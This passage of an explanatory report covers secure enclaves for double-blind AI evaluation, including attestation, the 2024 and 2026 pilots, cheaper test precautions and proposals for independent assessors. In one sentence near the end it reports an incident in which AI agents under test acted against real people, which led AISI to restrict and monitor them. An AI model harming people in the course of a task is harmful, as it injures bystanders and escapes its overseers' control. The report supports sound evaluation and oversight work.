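2. The developer or the tester rents a computer with such a chip and starts the enclave. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops.
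3. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these fingerprints, which proves to both sides what is running. Engineers call this attestation.
4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expected. If they match, the developer sends in the model, and the tester sends in the questions and the program that runs the test.
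5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The fifth step is a problem because the developer's code can reveal how the model is built, and the tester's code can reveal how the test works. Bucknall and colleagues had criticised an earlier proposal for outside audits because the model's owner would have had to see and approve all the auditor's code. The newer method lets either side hide passages of its code. The software checks that these passages use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, which cannot send data out of the enclave.

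### What each side must still trust

An enclave reduces the number of people the two sides must trust, but they must still trust the chip's manufacturer, which could break the system by mishandling its keys or colluding with the company that runs the computer. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also closed to outside inspection.

Both sides also rely on the rest of the software having no serious flaws. WhatsApp uses enclaves so that AI can summarise users' messages without WhatsApp's owner, Meta, reading them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system and concluded in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that developers must include all critical data in the fingerprints, check any other data before trusting it, and test thoroughly for components that misbehave. An enclave can therefore produce a valid signature and still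 be insecure if the signature leaves out something important.

Attestation can show the tester which code ran, but not that the developer will release the same model. For that, the enclave would need to record a fingerprint of the weights, and someone would need to compare it with a fingerprint of the model that customers later use. The developer accepts that a tester who receives the model's answers can learn something from them, as with any API.

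### The 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI

OpenMined first tried this approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used no real secrets from either side. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI.

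The two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. With a real model and real questions, lawyers and security staff would presumably need much longer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the same trial as keeping Anthropic's weights and AISI's dataset private. The design was meant to do this, but the trial could not show that either organisation would trust the design with something valuable. The trial also left the model's architecture visible, which most developers of closed models would not accept.

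### The 2026 pilots with Google DeepMind

In 2026, Google DeepMind put one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

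*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August a pilot in which Google could not see the testers' questions and the testers could not see the model's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's answers either, which matters because an answer often reveals the question.

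The model was small and already available to customers, though Google calls it "frontier-class". The technical report does not give its size, but the model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which has room for at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, so an enclave for one would have to span many chips. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between those chips could reveal how a model is built.

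The pilot with AVERI also fell short of the full design in three ways:

- Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its fingerprint.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

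The last of these is the most serious, because an enclave is supposed to protect the tester from the company that runs the computer, and Google both ran the cloud and owned the model under test. There is no sign that Google abused its position, and the arrangement was still better than sending the questions through an ordinary API. A later test could run on another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, with an independent party checking the signatures.

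Nobody has published the price of either pilot. The report puts the extra computing at under 5%, but the figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Developing the software took much more money. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on enclaves and frontier models. The main expense of each further test would probably be lawyers' and engineers' time on agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues call the primary bottleneck.

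Developers may have commercial reasons to improve the technology anyway. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for using similar hardware to protect customers' data, a model's weights, or both. NIST has also arranged to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

For now, enclaves are best suited to a fixed set of secret questions, such as a government's questions about weapons. They are harder to use for red-teaming, where testers change their approach after every answer and may want tools the developer has not yet approved. They also don't show testers how the developer uses its models internally.

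### Simpler precautions

Most tests do not need an enclave. The table compares some cheaper measures.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at the developer's offices | Copies of weights or documents leaving the company | The developer can more easily see the tester's methods |
| Locked-down computers | Copying files, installing unsafe software, or logging in from elsewhere | A tester can still remember or photograph what is on the screen |
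| Access logs | Leaks that nobody can trace | They help most after the damage is done |
| Vetted staff | Spies and people with a history of misconduct | Honest people still make mistakes, and vetting takes time |
| Staged release of information | Testers holding secrets they do not need | It can slow down a short test |

Of these proposals, on-site testing best protects documents and internal systems. During METR's three weeks inside Anthropic, a tester could examine monitoring systems that the company could not easily have sent elsewhere. For weights, a remote connection to the developer's servers can give similar protection without the travel. Both arrangements allow the study of a model's internals that Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider necessary in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, but neither hides the tester's questions from the developer.

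Staged release could also show how much extra access helps testers. A developer could first let them attack a model with only an ordinary customer's knowledge, then give them the design of the filters. If the testers recorded what they found at each stage, readers could compare the results.

Testers also need to control what the models can do. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident in which agents acted against real people. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Restricting internet access also makes it harder for an agent to send a developer's secrets or AISI's questions to outsiders. It does not stop a dishonest employee from leaking them, and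 vetting and logs would be more useful for that.

### Independent assessors for the US programme

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal of 9 October 2026, written by Mingyan Liu, addresses two risks that better security would not reduce. The NSA could make mistakes when it decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409, and officials could show favouritism when they choose trusted partners.

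Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These organisations, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government but are not ordinary agencies. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed.

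Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it. Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable, since the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

The proposal would help with technical mistakes, because specialists outside the NSA could question a test or its result. The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. Involving them would also give more people access to developers' secrets. If the assessment had to fit within the 30-day review, the centres might have time only for a quick check of the NSA's work.

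Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, such as running critical infrastructure. This seems easier to justify than Liu's first proposal, because it would give nobody new access to developers' secrets.

NIST could add security requirements to the criteria. For example, because of the reported access to Mythos through a contractor, a partner might have to show that it controls its contractors' accounts and closes them promptly. The government could publish these requirements without naming the partners that met them.

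### Deciding on publication before the test

Better security removes one reason for a developer to block a report, but the developer keeps its contractual right to do so. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that both sides coordinate disclosure. They also suggest legal protection for good-faith research. These terms would help a developer fix a problem quickly, but do not settle whether the tester may publish a finding if the developer objects.

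An enclave could help if both sides agreed on publication before the test. Under the method Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides submit their code and choose at that point who will receive the result. They could also sign a contract that lets the tester publish the overall score, whatever it is. The developer would then have to accept or refuse publication before it knew whether the score was embarrassing. The tester or a neutral party should start the enclave, because whoever starts it can also switch it off.

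Such a contract would need an exception for results that could help criminals, perhaps with a delay while the developer fixed the weakness. It would also work better for a score than for a written judgement, which the two sides cannot approve in advance. A developer could make the same promise in an ordinary NDA, without any special hardware.
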